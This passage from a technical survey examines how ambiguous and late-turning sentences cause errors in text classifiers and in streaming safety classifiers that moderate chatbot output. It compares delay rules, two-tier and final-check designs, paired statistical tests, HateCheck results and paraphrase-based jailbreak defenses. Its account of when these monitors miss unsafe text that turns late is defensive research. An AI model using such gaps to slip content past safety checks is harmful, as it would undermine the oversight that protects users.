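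*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, raised BERT's accuracy from 9.5% to 54.3% on the HANS pairs that test the most general version of the overlap shortcut, with a spread of about 19 points between training runs. Guessing would give 50% on these pairs, so the method removes much of BERT's bias towards answering yes, but the result doesn't show that the model now judges such pairs well.

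### Rewordings and ambiguous sentences

Rewording is meant to change a text's grammar but keep its meaning. The sentence "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" is ambiguous, and each of its two readings has an unambiguous rewording: "Because of its breakfast, we did not choose the Grand" and "We chose the Grand, but not because of its breakfast." A classifier should give the ambiguous sentence the same verdict as the rewording that matches what the writer meant.

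A classifier can reach that verdict through a shortcut, without using either reading. If it has learned that "We did not" signals a complaint, it will label the breakfast sentence a complaint in any context. It will also mislabel "We did not want to leave", which isn't ambiguous. An error on an ambiguous sentence is therefore weak evidence that ambiguity caused the error, unless the same classifier correctly labels unambiguous sentences of similar form.

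HANS, which includes the three garden-path constructions described earlier, illustrates the difficulty. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 2% on object-or-clause sentences, 10% on object-or-subject sentences and 0% on reduced relatives. Word overlap explains these failures. It also explains BERT's low scores on sentences without such ambiguity, which were 0% on swapped subjects and objects and 6% on sentences such as "The managers near the scientist shouted". The garden-path scores are therefore not evidence that BERT, which is bidirectional, failed to use the later words to correct its first reading.

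The experiments with omitted patterns come closer to separating the two causes. When BERT had trained on most of the HANS patterns but not the garden-path type being tested, it scored 10% on object-or-clause sentences, 57% on object-or-subject sentences and 7% on reduced relatives. Two of the three types stayed very hard even after training had weakened the overlap shortcut elsewhere. Temporary ambiguity may be the reason, but BERT's scores on other omitted patterns where overlap misleads ranged from 0% to 100%. HANS also gives no scores for unambiguous versions of the garden-path sentences.

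Ambiguity can also distort experiments that test classifiers on reworded sentences. If the new wording allows a second reading, a change in the classifier's verdict may be justified. Among the AdvGLUE examples that passed the automatic filter, Wang and colleagues discarded around 30% to 40% because people disagreed about the label, and another 20% to 30% because most people chose a different label from the original. Without such checks, a study would count many of these examples as classifier errors.

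## Classifiers that decide before the text is complete

A streaming classifier scores a text while a person or a model is still writing it, so it may have to decide before the word that resolves an ambiguity has been written. Companies use such classifiers because chatbots show their answers word by word. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of a classifier that needs the complete answer. A company using one can either show answers immediately and withdraw flagged ones after users have read them, or make every user wait until the answer has been checked.

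Checking only the user's request is faster but blocks too much. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) sent 6,000 requests to seven open models. About half of the requests were labeled "malicious", but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any model.

### From prefix to verdict

The part of a text that exists so far is its prefix. Each time the writer adds a token, the classifier computes a score

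$$c_i = P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{request},\, t_1 \dots t_i)$$

and a decision rule turns the scores so far into a choice between stopping the text and letting it continue. Causal models suit this work because each token's state depends only on the prefix, so one pass over the text yields a score for every prefix. It can be very fast. HaloGuard 2.0, a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters that Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) present in *HaloGuard 2.0*, needs 0.37 milliseconds per token for each answer when it watches 64 answers at once.

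Under Schirmer and colleagues' rule, a single token past the threshold $\theta$ raises the alarm. Li and colleagues' delay-$k$ rule waits for $k$ such tokens:

$$\text{alarm at token } i \quad \text{if} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbf{1}\{c_j \ge \theta\} \ge k$$

In their tests, a larger $k$ raised precision (the share of flagged texts that were harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98, but lowered recall (the share of harmful texts that the classifier flagged) from about 0.99 to 0.91. Li and colleagues suggest a small $k$ for children's content and a larger one for customer service, where needless interruptions annoy people.

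The high-scoring tokens need not be adjacent and the count never falls, so the same $k$ is more likely to flag a longer text. If each token of a harmless text has an independent 1% chance of scoring above the threshold and $k = 3$, the chance of a false alarm is 8% for a text of 100 tokens and 88% for one of 500.

HaloGuard 2.0 flags an answer if one token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues wanted a rule that could flag an answer of one to three tokens. They point out that rules requiring a long run of high scores do well on benchmarks only because the unsafe answers there are long. They also list two errors that streaming adds to the usual ones: stopping a text that would have stayed safe, and stopping an unsafe text only after the reader has seen something unsafe. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes streaming classifiers' tendency to block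 sensitive but harmless text to the missing later tokens.

### Two reviews that turn late

Suppose the hotel chain scores reviews as guests type them, and an alarm invites the guest to chat with a manager. One guest writes "I would recommend this hotel to nobody". This is not strictly a garden-path sentence, since its grammatical structure never changes, but it reads like praise until the last word. These invented scores give the probability that the finished review will be a complaint:

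| I | would | recommend | this | hotel | to | nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The other guest writes "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short", which turns the opposite way:

| We | regretted | our | stay | at | the | Grand | was | so | short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

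With a threshold of 0.5, except for HaloGuard 2.0's rule, which has its own, the verdicts are as follows.

| Rule | "… to nobody" (a complaint) | "… was so short" (praise) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-1 | Flagged at "nobody" | False alarm at "regretted" |
| Delay-2 | Missed | False alarm at "our" |
| Delay-7 | Missed | Passed |
| HaloGuard 2.0's rule | Flagged at "nobody" | False alarm at "our" |
| Average score of the whole review | Missed (0.22) | False alarm (0.57) |
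| Score at the last word only | Flagged | Passed |

No value of $k$ classifies both reviews correctly at this threshold, because the first needs $k = 1$ and the second needs at least 7. A full stop after "nobody" would add another high-scoring token, which would make delay-2 work but not delay-3. Raising the threshold to 0.95 with $k = 1$ would classify both correctly, but would miss every complaint that never scores that high. The score at the last word works at the ordinary threshold, but a rule that uses only this score has to wait for the end of the text.

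### How much a prefix reveals

For most texts, deciding early lowers accuracy only slightly. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete answers, then tested them on only the opening of each answer, lengthening it in steps of 10%. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. After 30% of the answer, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their performance on complete answers. The best of the five, a version of Llama Guard, scored about 0.05 from the request alone, 0.78 after 30% of the answer and 0.885 on the whole answer.

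Some of this early signal comes from the request. The other four classifiers reached between 55% and 72% of their full score without any of the answer as input. Mishra and colleagues also tested only fixed prefixes and did not run a monitor that stops texts, so they do not know how many harmless answers one would cut off.

An average of this kind barely reflects performance on texts whose meaning changes late, because such texts are rare in the data. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in Lenin and colleagues' first training set, only 3,122 (2.2%) contained any safe text before the harm began. On a test set with the same mix, a classifier could miss all of these answers and still have a recall of 97.8%.

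Lenin and colleagues' classifier could also do well in training by judging the request and ignoring the answer, because nearly every unsafe answer was unsafe from its first token. They tested this with pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, and the classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it further on 106,043 answers aimed at its errors, in which about half of the unsafe answers turned unsafe partway through, and averaged the weights of the old and new models. False alarms on six benchmarks fell by 38%, and the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

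### Stopping before anything has happened

Developers often report how early their classifiers react. Li and colleagues' classifier needed 18% of an answer's tokens on average. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the unsafe answers its streaming classifier detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. That figure leaves out the unsafe answers the classifier missed, and it doesn't show whether anything unsafe had appeared when the classifier flagged the answer.

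For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 answers where the unsafe passage was easy to locate. Two streaming classifiers, Qwen3Guard-Stream and the one by Li and colleagues, tended to stop the text before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to keywords that trigger the classifiers regardless of context. A classifier that reacts to keywords in this way would also tend to judge "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" by the word "regretted".

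Their own system, NExT-Guard, stopped texts at positions that closely followed the distribution of the human marks. It starts from a classifier trained on complete texts and re-expresses its internal states as features with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Hanna and Mueller used. Each feature $j$ receives a weight

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

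where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its peak activation in unsafe and safe texts. The score of a token is the weighted sum of the activations of the top features, typically 32. Nobody has to label individual tokens to train it.

The comparison calls for caution, partly because two distributions can match even if the system stops some answers too early and others too late. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) adds that a sentence containing unsafe content typically opens with neutral words, so a benchmark that marks whole sentences doesn't define exactly where the unsafe content begins. A more serious concern is that NExT-Guard may stop too many safe answers for its good timing on unsafe ones to be of much use. *PGuard* reports a retest in which NExT-Guard flagged 44% of harmless answers, averaged over two test sets designed to provoke false alarms, while Qwen3Guard-Stream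 flagged 0.45% and Li and colleagues' classifier 6.2%. The retest may be unfair to NExT-Guard, because the PGuard team had to choose its settings themselves and ran it on a general language model, whereas Fang and colleagues' main version used a safety classifier.

### Training on unfinished text

A classifier trained only on complete texts treats a prefix as if it were a complete text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers when it judged them whole, but 37% when it judged every prefix. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. On the paper's own test set, the classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 95.4 on complete texts, but it wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless texts at some point when it judged their prefixes.

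Li and colleagues trained their streaming classifier on labels for single tokens as well as whole answers, and it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of harmless answers. But the token labels were crude, because a language model picked out the harmful sentences and software then marked every noun, verb and adjective in them as harmful. Applied to complaints, this method would mark "recommend" and "hotel" in "I would recommend this hotel to nobody", although neither word suggests a complaint until the guest types "nobody". Labels like these may encourage the early stops that Fang and colleagues observed.

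Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, avoid token labels. The usual method trains the classifier to predict the final label $y$ from every prefix, so "I would recommend" counts as a complaint in this one review and as praise in many others. Such targets are noisy. Their method instead uses the fact that a correct probability must equal the average of the probabilities that could follow it:

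$$p(y \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{t+1}}\big[\,p(y \mid x_{\le t+1})\,\big]$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the prefix of $t$ tokens. Suppose that after "I would recommend this hotel to", 4% of guests write "nobody", which raises the complaint score to 0.98, and the rest write something like "everyone", which lowers it to 0.001. The correct score before the last word is $0.04 \times 0.98 + 0.96 \times 0.001 \approx 0.04$. This score is correct even for a guest who is about to write "nobody", so no amount of training could enable the classifier to detect that complaint before the last word.

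To train the classifier, Maystre and colleagues use its own prediction one token later as the target for each prefix, and the true label only at the end:

$$\mathcal{L} = H\big[\delta_y \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le T})\big] + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} H\big[p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x_{\le t+1}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\le t})\big]$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the prediction matches the target. The distribution $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the true label, and $T$ is the length of the text. The model's parameters are here written $\theta$, and $\theta'$ is an earlier version of them. In practice, the target blends predictions from several later tokens with the true label.

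The gains on film reviews were small. Compared with the usual method, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.7% after 4 tokens, from 74.7% to 75.7% after 16, and from 94.4% to 94.9% on complete reviews. The gains were larger on short prefixes of medical abstracts, where accuracy after 4 tokens rose from 30.5% to 33.7%. Much can depend on the rest of a text, since both methods' accuracy on film reviews after 4 tokens was closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to their accuracy on complete reviews.

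Maystre and colleagues also found that predictions changed less from token to token, which should reduce false alarms from brief spikes. If the consistency condition held exactly, a text whose score had just reached 0.9 would have at least a 90% chance of being unsafe, so stopping at that score would be a false alarm at most one time in ten. Reviews like the one about the short stay would be among those false alarms.

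### Waiting for the end of the sentence

A compromise is to judge the text only at natural breaks. Yu and colleagues' system, SentGuard, holds tokens in a buffer until it reaches punctuation that ends a sentence. It then judges everything written so far and releases the new sentence to the reader only if it classifies the text as safe. The language model writes the next sentence during this check, so the reader notices a delay only before the first sentence. *C-SafeGen* (2026) describes a similar system that calls the classifier when a claim is complete and can go back and have the model rewrite that claim.

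SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and raised false alarms in 7.4% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which scores every token, had slightly fewer false alarms on two of the five test sets but was slower to detect unsafe answers. On one of those two sets, it flagged 53% of unsafe answers within two sentences, compared with SentGuard's 89%.

With the invented scores, a classifier that waited for the end of the sentence would label both hotel reviews correctly. Waiting would not help with "We hated the Grand. That is what we tell our friends, so that we can always get a room," because the second sentence reverses the meaning of the first.

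### Passing flagged text to a slower model

A company can also have a fast classifier check every text and send only the ones it flags to a slower, more careful model. *PGuard* tests this two-tier design. Its first tier reads the internal states of the model that is writing the answer, which adds little computation. Its second tier, YuFeng-XGuard, is a separate model that reasons before it gives a verdict. The first tier flagged 0.215% of answers to ordinary instructions, about one in 465, and 0.056% remained blocked after the second tier's review.

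If the first tier catches a share $r_1$ of unsafe texts and the second confirms a share $r_2$ of those, the recall of the whole system is

$$r = r_1 r_2 \le r_1$$

The second tier can therefore remove false alarms but cannot recover a text that the first tier passed. In a test with riskier requests, adding the second tier raised precision on answers from 95% to 100% and left recall at 86.4%. These percentages are based on only 22 unsafe answers, of which the first tier caught 19, and one false alarm, which the second tier removed. The slower model alone also caught 19. Since the two tiers together caught 19 as well, both must have missed the same three.

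In the hotel example, a first tier with a delay-2 rule would clear "I would recommend this hotel to nobody", and the slower model would never receive it. Lowering the first tier's threshold would help only if the threshold were low enough to flag ordinary praise too. Scoring only every tenth token, which PGuard offers as a way to save computation, creates a similar gap if the last few words fall between two scores. A lower threshold does help with other misses, and it may be practical, because a first tier that sent 5% of texts to the slower model would still reduce that model's work by 95%.

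Even false alarms can be corrected only if the slower model sees more text than the first tier did. If the first tier stops the review at "We regretted", the slower model receives only those two words, which are good grounds for predicting a complaint. To clear the guest, the system has to let the text continue, hidden from the reader if necessary, and give the slower model the longer version.

### A final check of the complete text

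The most direct remedy for late turns is to classify the complete text once more, whatever the earlier scores were. This final check would catch the complaint that ends in "nobody" under any delay rule, provided that it covers every text, not only the flagged ones. It requires one more pass per text and can use a different kind of classifier, such as a bidirectional model, which can use later text to reinterpret the opening. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a bidirectional model with 0.4 billion parameters wrongly flagged 3% of harmless answers when given the whole answers and 9% when given their prefixes.

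A final check can undo a false alarm only if the earlier alarm did not end the text. A system could stop a text immediately only for a very high score, such as HaloGuard 2.0's 0.975, and hold back the rest of the text until the final check after a lower-scoring alarm. The review about the short stay, whose score peaks at 0.90, would then continue to its end and pass. This would delay some harmless texts. None of these studies tested such an arrangement on texts whose meaning changes near the end.

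The final check is most useful when nobody acts on the text until it is finished, as with an email or a command that an AI system is about to run. In those cases, a company can often do without the streaming classifier. In a live chat, the reader may already have seen the unsafe part, and the final check can only withdraw it.

A classifier can still be wrong after reading the whole text. Some sentences, such as "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast", are ambiguous even when complete. And if the final check uses a causal model, later words don't change the states it computed for the opening, so a reading that those words rule out may still affect the score.

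## How to test whether ambiguity causes a classifier's errors

If the hotel chain's classifier labels "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" a complaint, the cause may be the gloomy word "regretted" rather than the ambiguity. Collecting more errors doesn't show which is responsible. *Echoes of Discord* (2025), a study that predicts how hateful commenters react to replies, sorted 200 sampled predictions by the apparent cause of error, attributing 23% of cases to negation and 10% to intricate syntax. But it did not test the model on simpler sentences with the same meaning, which the model might also have got wrong.

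### Four versions of each sentence

The first step is to pair the ambiguous sentence with an unambiguous version. Adding "that" gives "We regretted that our stay at the Grand was so short." If the classifier labels this version correctly, the word "regretted" can't be the whole explanation for its error on the original, because both sentences contain it.

But the twin also adds the word "that", which might affect the score for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. A second pair of sentences measures this effect. "We were sorry" means much the same as "We regretted" but cannot take "our stay" as its object, so the sentence is unambiguous with or without "that". The invented scores below give the probability of a complaint.

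| Sentence | Without "that" | With "that" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| We regretted (that) our stay at the Grand was so short. | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| We were sorry (that) our stay at the Grand was so short. | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

The effect of ambiguity is the difference between the two differences:

$$E = (c_{\text{ambiguous}} - c_{\text{twin}}) - (c_{\text{control, short}} - c_{\text{control, long}}) = 0.27 - 0.06 = 0.21$$

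Leaving out "that" raises the score by 6 points when it creates no ambiguity and by 27 points when it does. The difference of 21 points is the estimated effect of ambiguity. The word "regretted" adds 17 points even in the unambiguous versions (0.35 − 0.18). A developer who compared only the first and last scores would find a gap of 44 points and might attribute all of it to ambiguity.

Linguists use the same logic to test language models. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (Wilcox, Vani and Levy, 2021) compares sentences such as "The artist (that was) painted a portrait was impressed with the work" with controls that replace "painted" with "drawn". "Painted" can be mistaken for the main verb, but "drawn" cannot. Adding "that was" should therefore reduce surprise at "was impressed" more in the "painted" sentences than in the "drawn" ones.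 It did for most items, both in the four models tested and in people's reaction times. Ding's controls for commas and verbs, described earlier, work the same way.

The result depends partly on whether effects are measured in probability or log-odds. The same effect usually changes a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1, so two equal effects can look different in probability. In log-odds, leaving out "that" adds 0.36 to the control sentence. The same increase would raise the twin from 0.35 to about 0.44, which is 9 points instead of 6, leaving 18 points for ambiguity. It is safer to calculate the ambiguity effect on both scales and to distrust one that appears on only one of them.

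A developer should also report all four scores. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, argue that a difference-in-differences can hide what a model has learned. On their 33 sets of sentences, GPT-2 passed a difference-in-differences test 87.9% of the time but a simpler test of preference only 51.5% of the time. The simpler test was unreliable because it compared words with very different frequencies, such as "you" and "soon". They recommend comparing the same words in two contexts where possible. In the hotel test, an effect of 0.21 could also arise if the ambiguous sentence and its twin had equal scores and the control score fell by 21 points without "that", which only the separate scores would show.

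### Controls for punctuation, vocabulary and word order

The same design works when the twin differs in punctuation. "After we left the Grand sent us flowers" has a twin with a comma after "left". The control pair is "After we arrived the Grand sent us flowers", with and without a comma after "arrived". Neither version is ambiguous, because "arrived" can't take the hotel as its object. Comparing the two pairs cancels the effect of the comma itself, including the extra character.

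Controlling for vocabulary takes more care. *Priors in Time* (2025), a study of models' internal states, uses 50 garden-path sentences, including "The old man the boat". The control for that sentence, "The sailors man the boat", replaces "old" with "sailors". A classifier trained on hotel reviews may well treat "old" as a sign of a complaint whatever the grammar. Comparing its outputs on "The old own the boat" and "The sailors own the boat" would measure that effect, because "own" cannot be mistaken for a noun.

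For lasting ambiguity, the twin can use the same words in a different order. For example, the twin of "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" can be "Because of its breakfast, we did not choose the Grand." The control pair replaces "did not choose" with "avoided" in both sentences, so neither order is ambiguous. The original has no correct label on its own, so the developer has to put the same context before all four versions. After "We stayed at the Plaza", all four are complaints.

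### Confirming the readings and labels

People should check the sentences before they are given to the classifier. For a garden-path sentence, they need to agree on what the full sentence means. The developer also needs to test whether the opening misleads readers, which can be done by showing other people "We regretted our stay at the Grand" and asking them to finish the sentence. If most of them continue with "was" or another verb, the opening doesn't mislead most readers.

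Each person should see only one version, as in the experiments by Amouyal and colleagues, because seeing the twin would reveal the answer. Sentences that remain ambiguous when read in full need a different check. For *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025), annotators wrote down every plausible interpretation of each sentence and its unambiguous versions. The dataset includes only sentences that they could not easily disambiguate.

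Existing datasets can supply some of the pairs. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) used AmbiEnt, a dataset of ambiguous sentences with rewrites that settle the meaning. They paired each sentence with each of its rewrites and kept all the pairs from one sentence together when they divided the data for training and validation. A developer would still have to write control pairs, because the AmbiEnt pairs have none.

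### Counting misses and false alarms separately

Ambiguity can raise or lower a score. The opening of the review about the short stay could cause a false alarm. "We found the lovely pool was closed" could cause a miss, because it opens like praise and turns into a complaint. If ambiguity raised scores by 20 points in sentences like the first and lowered them by 20 points in sentences like the second, the average effect would be zero even though ambiguity caused both kinds of error.

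A combined figure can also hide which kind of error a classifier makes. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tests whether classifiers of mixed Hindi and English text can tell sentences that use a slur abusively from sentences that object to it. The highest consistency on pairs was 82%. The best model missed 14 of the 72 abusive sentences but wrongly flagged none of the 72 that objected to a slur.

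### Testing paired verdicts

Scores show how far ambiguity moves a classifier, but verdicts show whether the movement matters. Suppose the classifier judges 100 ambiguous reviews, all praise, and their 100 twins, with these invented results:

| | Ambiguous version right | Ambiguous version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Twin right | 81 | 9 |
| Twin wrong | 2 | 8 |

The classifier is right about 90 twins and 83 ambiguous reviews. The 89 pairs in which both verdicts are right or both are wrong tell us nothing about which version is harder. Among the other 11, the ambiguous version was the wrong one 9 times. If ambiguity made no difference, each of these pairs would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of at least 9 heads in 11 tosses is

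$$p = \sum_{k=9}^{11} \binom{11}{k} \Big/ 2^{11} = \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

This is an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The one-sided form suits a developer who decided beforehand to look only for harm from ambiguity. A standard test that treats the two groups of reviews as unrelated gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the same data, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

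Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the exact test to find out whether compressing a model has made it less accurate. In a typical case, with accuracy around 50% and a tenth of the results changing, they calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2. Their formula for the test's power also shows how many pairs a developer needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level,

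$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

where $f$ is the share of pairs with one right and one wrong verdict and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy. With $f$ at 11%, a difference of 7 points requires about 140 pairs and a difference of 2 points about 1,700. Very small differences are out of reach. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes two models that split 241 disputed questions almost evenly, with one extra win for one of them. Confirming that difference would take about 2.4 million questions.

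McNemar's test compares the ambiguous sentences with their twins but doesn't subtract the effect seen in the control pairs. To subtract it, the developer can calculate the difference-in-differences for each set of four, then resample whole sets many times to see how much the average varies. Sets that differ only in the name of the hotel should be resampled together, because they are nearly identical. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, resample whole sentence templates 2,000 times for this reason.

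### HateCheck and its successors

The best-known model for a test of this kind is HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short texts for testing hate speech classifiers. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers check each function of a program separately. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and chose 29 functions to test. Eighteen of the tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless texts, each written as a minimal change to a hateful one.

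The tests on negation and quoted speech are the most relevant to grammar. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct for two versions of BERT, trained on different data, and two commercial systems.

| Texts | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed by negating a positive statement | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Harmless text that negates a hateful statement | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
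| Harmless text that quotes hate to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| All hateful texts | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless texts | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

SiftNinja flagged almost nothing, hateful or not, so its 96.2% on negated hate does not show that it handles negation well. Perspective had the opposite problem and flagged nearly every text that negated a hateful statement.

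HateCheck cannot measure the effect of ambiguity, because its creators deliberately avoided unclear cases. Five people labelled each text, and a text stayed only if at least four agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed 173 texts in total, including the 22 that failed and every other text from the same templates. They also warn that a good result on one test shows only the absence of a particular weakness. The same would apply to a test using garden-path sentences.

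Later collections apply the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests in each except Mandarin, which has 25. SGHateCheck covers the languages of Singapore. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adds Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It has 13,579 validated texts, and all three annotators had to agree on each one. It keeps the tests on negation and quoted speech.

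Models have only recently become far better at the original English tests. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three open models misjudged 77% to 94% of the texts that quote hate to condemn it. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models, which averaged 95% to 97% across hateful and harmless texts. One of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, still wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 texts with quoted hate.

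Wang and Song also show how a matched comparison can change the explanation for an error. The model GLM-5.3-Flash raised false alarms on 10.4% of harmless texts about Black people but on at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of that gap came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When they compared sentences that differed only in the group named, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. More of the gap in misses remained after matching. On hateful sentences matched in the same way, another model, Hy4 Preview, missed those about women 8.3 points more often than those about other groups.

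All four models disagreed with HateCheck's label on 26 texts. Of these, 24 targeted an individual or a group outside HateCheck's definition of hate speech, and the models applied a broader definition. Developers should therefore check the label again when several classifiers make the same supposed error on an ambiguous sentence.

### What moderation benchmarks cover

General moderation benchmarks sort texts by the kind of harm, not by grammar. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki et al., 2026) merges 13 datasets covering 106 subcategories, such as hate speech, sexism and privacy violations, none of which is for sentence structure. Its test set of about 6,700 texts is labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". The paper proposes using disagreement between annotators to identify uncertain cases. This might pick out some ambiguous sentences, but would mix them with texts that annotators disagree about because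 their values differ.

Other benchmarks vary one feature at a time, but not structural ambiguity. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced FlexBench, which varies how strictly a platform defines harm. XSTest contains harmless requests with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?", where the ambiguity lies in the word "bomb", not in the grammar. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a classifier that wrongly flagged 4% of XSTest's harmless requests. Developers already produce matched pairs in large numbers for training. The data for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) include 155,769 harmless versions of harmful texts, which keep the topic and vocabulary but change the intent.

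As of December 2026, repeated searches have found no controlled study of whether structural ambiguity causes errors in safety classifiers. The closest related work is probably *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which rates requests from 1 to 5 by how open their wording is to a harmless interpretation. The scale measures how obvious the writer's intent is, so a grammatically unambiguous request can still score 5. The studies of garden-path sentences compare them with unambiguous versions, but they measure word predictions and answers to questions, not safety verdicts.

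Nobody has measured this effect, so its size is unknown. A developer can measure it for a particular classifier with a few hundred sets of four short sentences.

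## Rewording the text before judging it

When a classifier's verdict depends on a text's wording as well as its meaning, a company can have a language model reword the text several times, then run the classifier on each version and combine the verdicts. This works well for errors that come from shortcuts, such as treating "We did not" as a sign of a complaint. It works less well for ambiguous sentences, because a rewording usually keeps one reading and drops the other.

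### Rewrite, judge, vote

An early version of the method protected chatbots against manipulated requests. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) made several altered copies of each request, had the chatbot answer every copy and used a second model to identify the refusals. The chatbot refused the request if most of the answers were refusals. To alter a copy, the system could correct the spelling, put the verbs into the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or change the formatting.

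Heavier rewriting removes more of the wording that might mislead a model, but it also damages ordinary requests. One of Ji and colleagues' examples asks for a film review written in English and entirely in lower case. Rewriting the request in the past tense makes it begin "Wrote a detailed review", which is no longer a request, and summarizing it drops the requirement to use English. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose a suitable rewrite for each request.

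Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, applied the same idea to text classifiers. They combined the labels given to a paraphrase, a summary and a version translated into another language and back. If all three labels differed, they used the summary's. Since running a large model on every text is expensive, they also trained a small local model to imitate the large model's rewrites.

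Voting works well when each vote is usually right. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the chance that a majority of $k$ independent votes is right, for odd $k$, when each is right with probability $r$:

$$P = \sum_{i=\lceil k/2 \rceil}^{k} \binom{k}{i} r^i (1-r)^{k-i}$$

If a classifier judges 80% of the rewordings of a text correctly, a majority vote over seven rewordings is right 97% of the time. If it judges fewer than half correctly, voting lowers accuracy, and adding more votes lowers it further.

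### What happens to an ambiguous sentence

A model asked to reword "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" might write "The breakfast put us off the Grand" or "We chose the Grand, but the breakfast wasn't the reason." Each version keeps only one reading, and keeping both is hard because the ambiguity depends on how the original words are arranged. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018), a guide to producing extra training examples, has a rule that a rewrite that resolves an ambiguity preserves the meaning only if the context supports that reading.

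*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) presents a method that detects ambiguous questions by altering them slightly. When a language model paraphrased the questions, it could remove ambiguity that was still detectable from repeated answers to the original. Fixed rules, which used dictionary synonyms and templates, preserved the ambiguity better. In all four settings tested, applying these rules mechanically worked better than giving them to a language model as instructions, probably because the model has to interpret a sentence to rewrite it.

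Even a mechanical rule can remove an ambiguity by accident. If it replaces "regretted" with "were sorry" in "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short", the misleading opening disappears.

That accident would be welcome, since the full sentence has only one meaning. Rewording can help with temporary ambiguity, provided the model doing it understands the sentence. If the model misreads the review and writes "We regretted our stay at the Grand, which was so short", it turns praise into a plain complaint, and a classifier that sees only the new version cannot correct the mistake.

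People also paraphrase garden-path sentences wrongly. Amouyal and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which participants often paraphrased "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" as saying that the boy washed the dog. In their own tests, a model was more likely to paraphrase a garden-path sentence wrongly if it gave a low probability to the right answer to a question about that sentence. Predicting paraphrase errors from this probability gave an average area under the curve of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one model both rewords and classifies text, the two steps will therefore probably fail on some of the same sentences.

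### The arithmetic of seven rewordings

Suppose a guest means the breakfast sentence as a complaint, and each of seven independent rewordings keeps that reading with probability 0.3. The chance that at least one keeps it is

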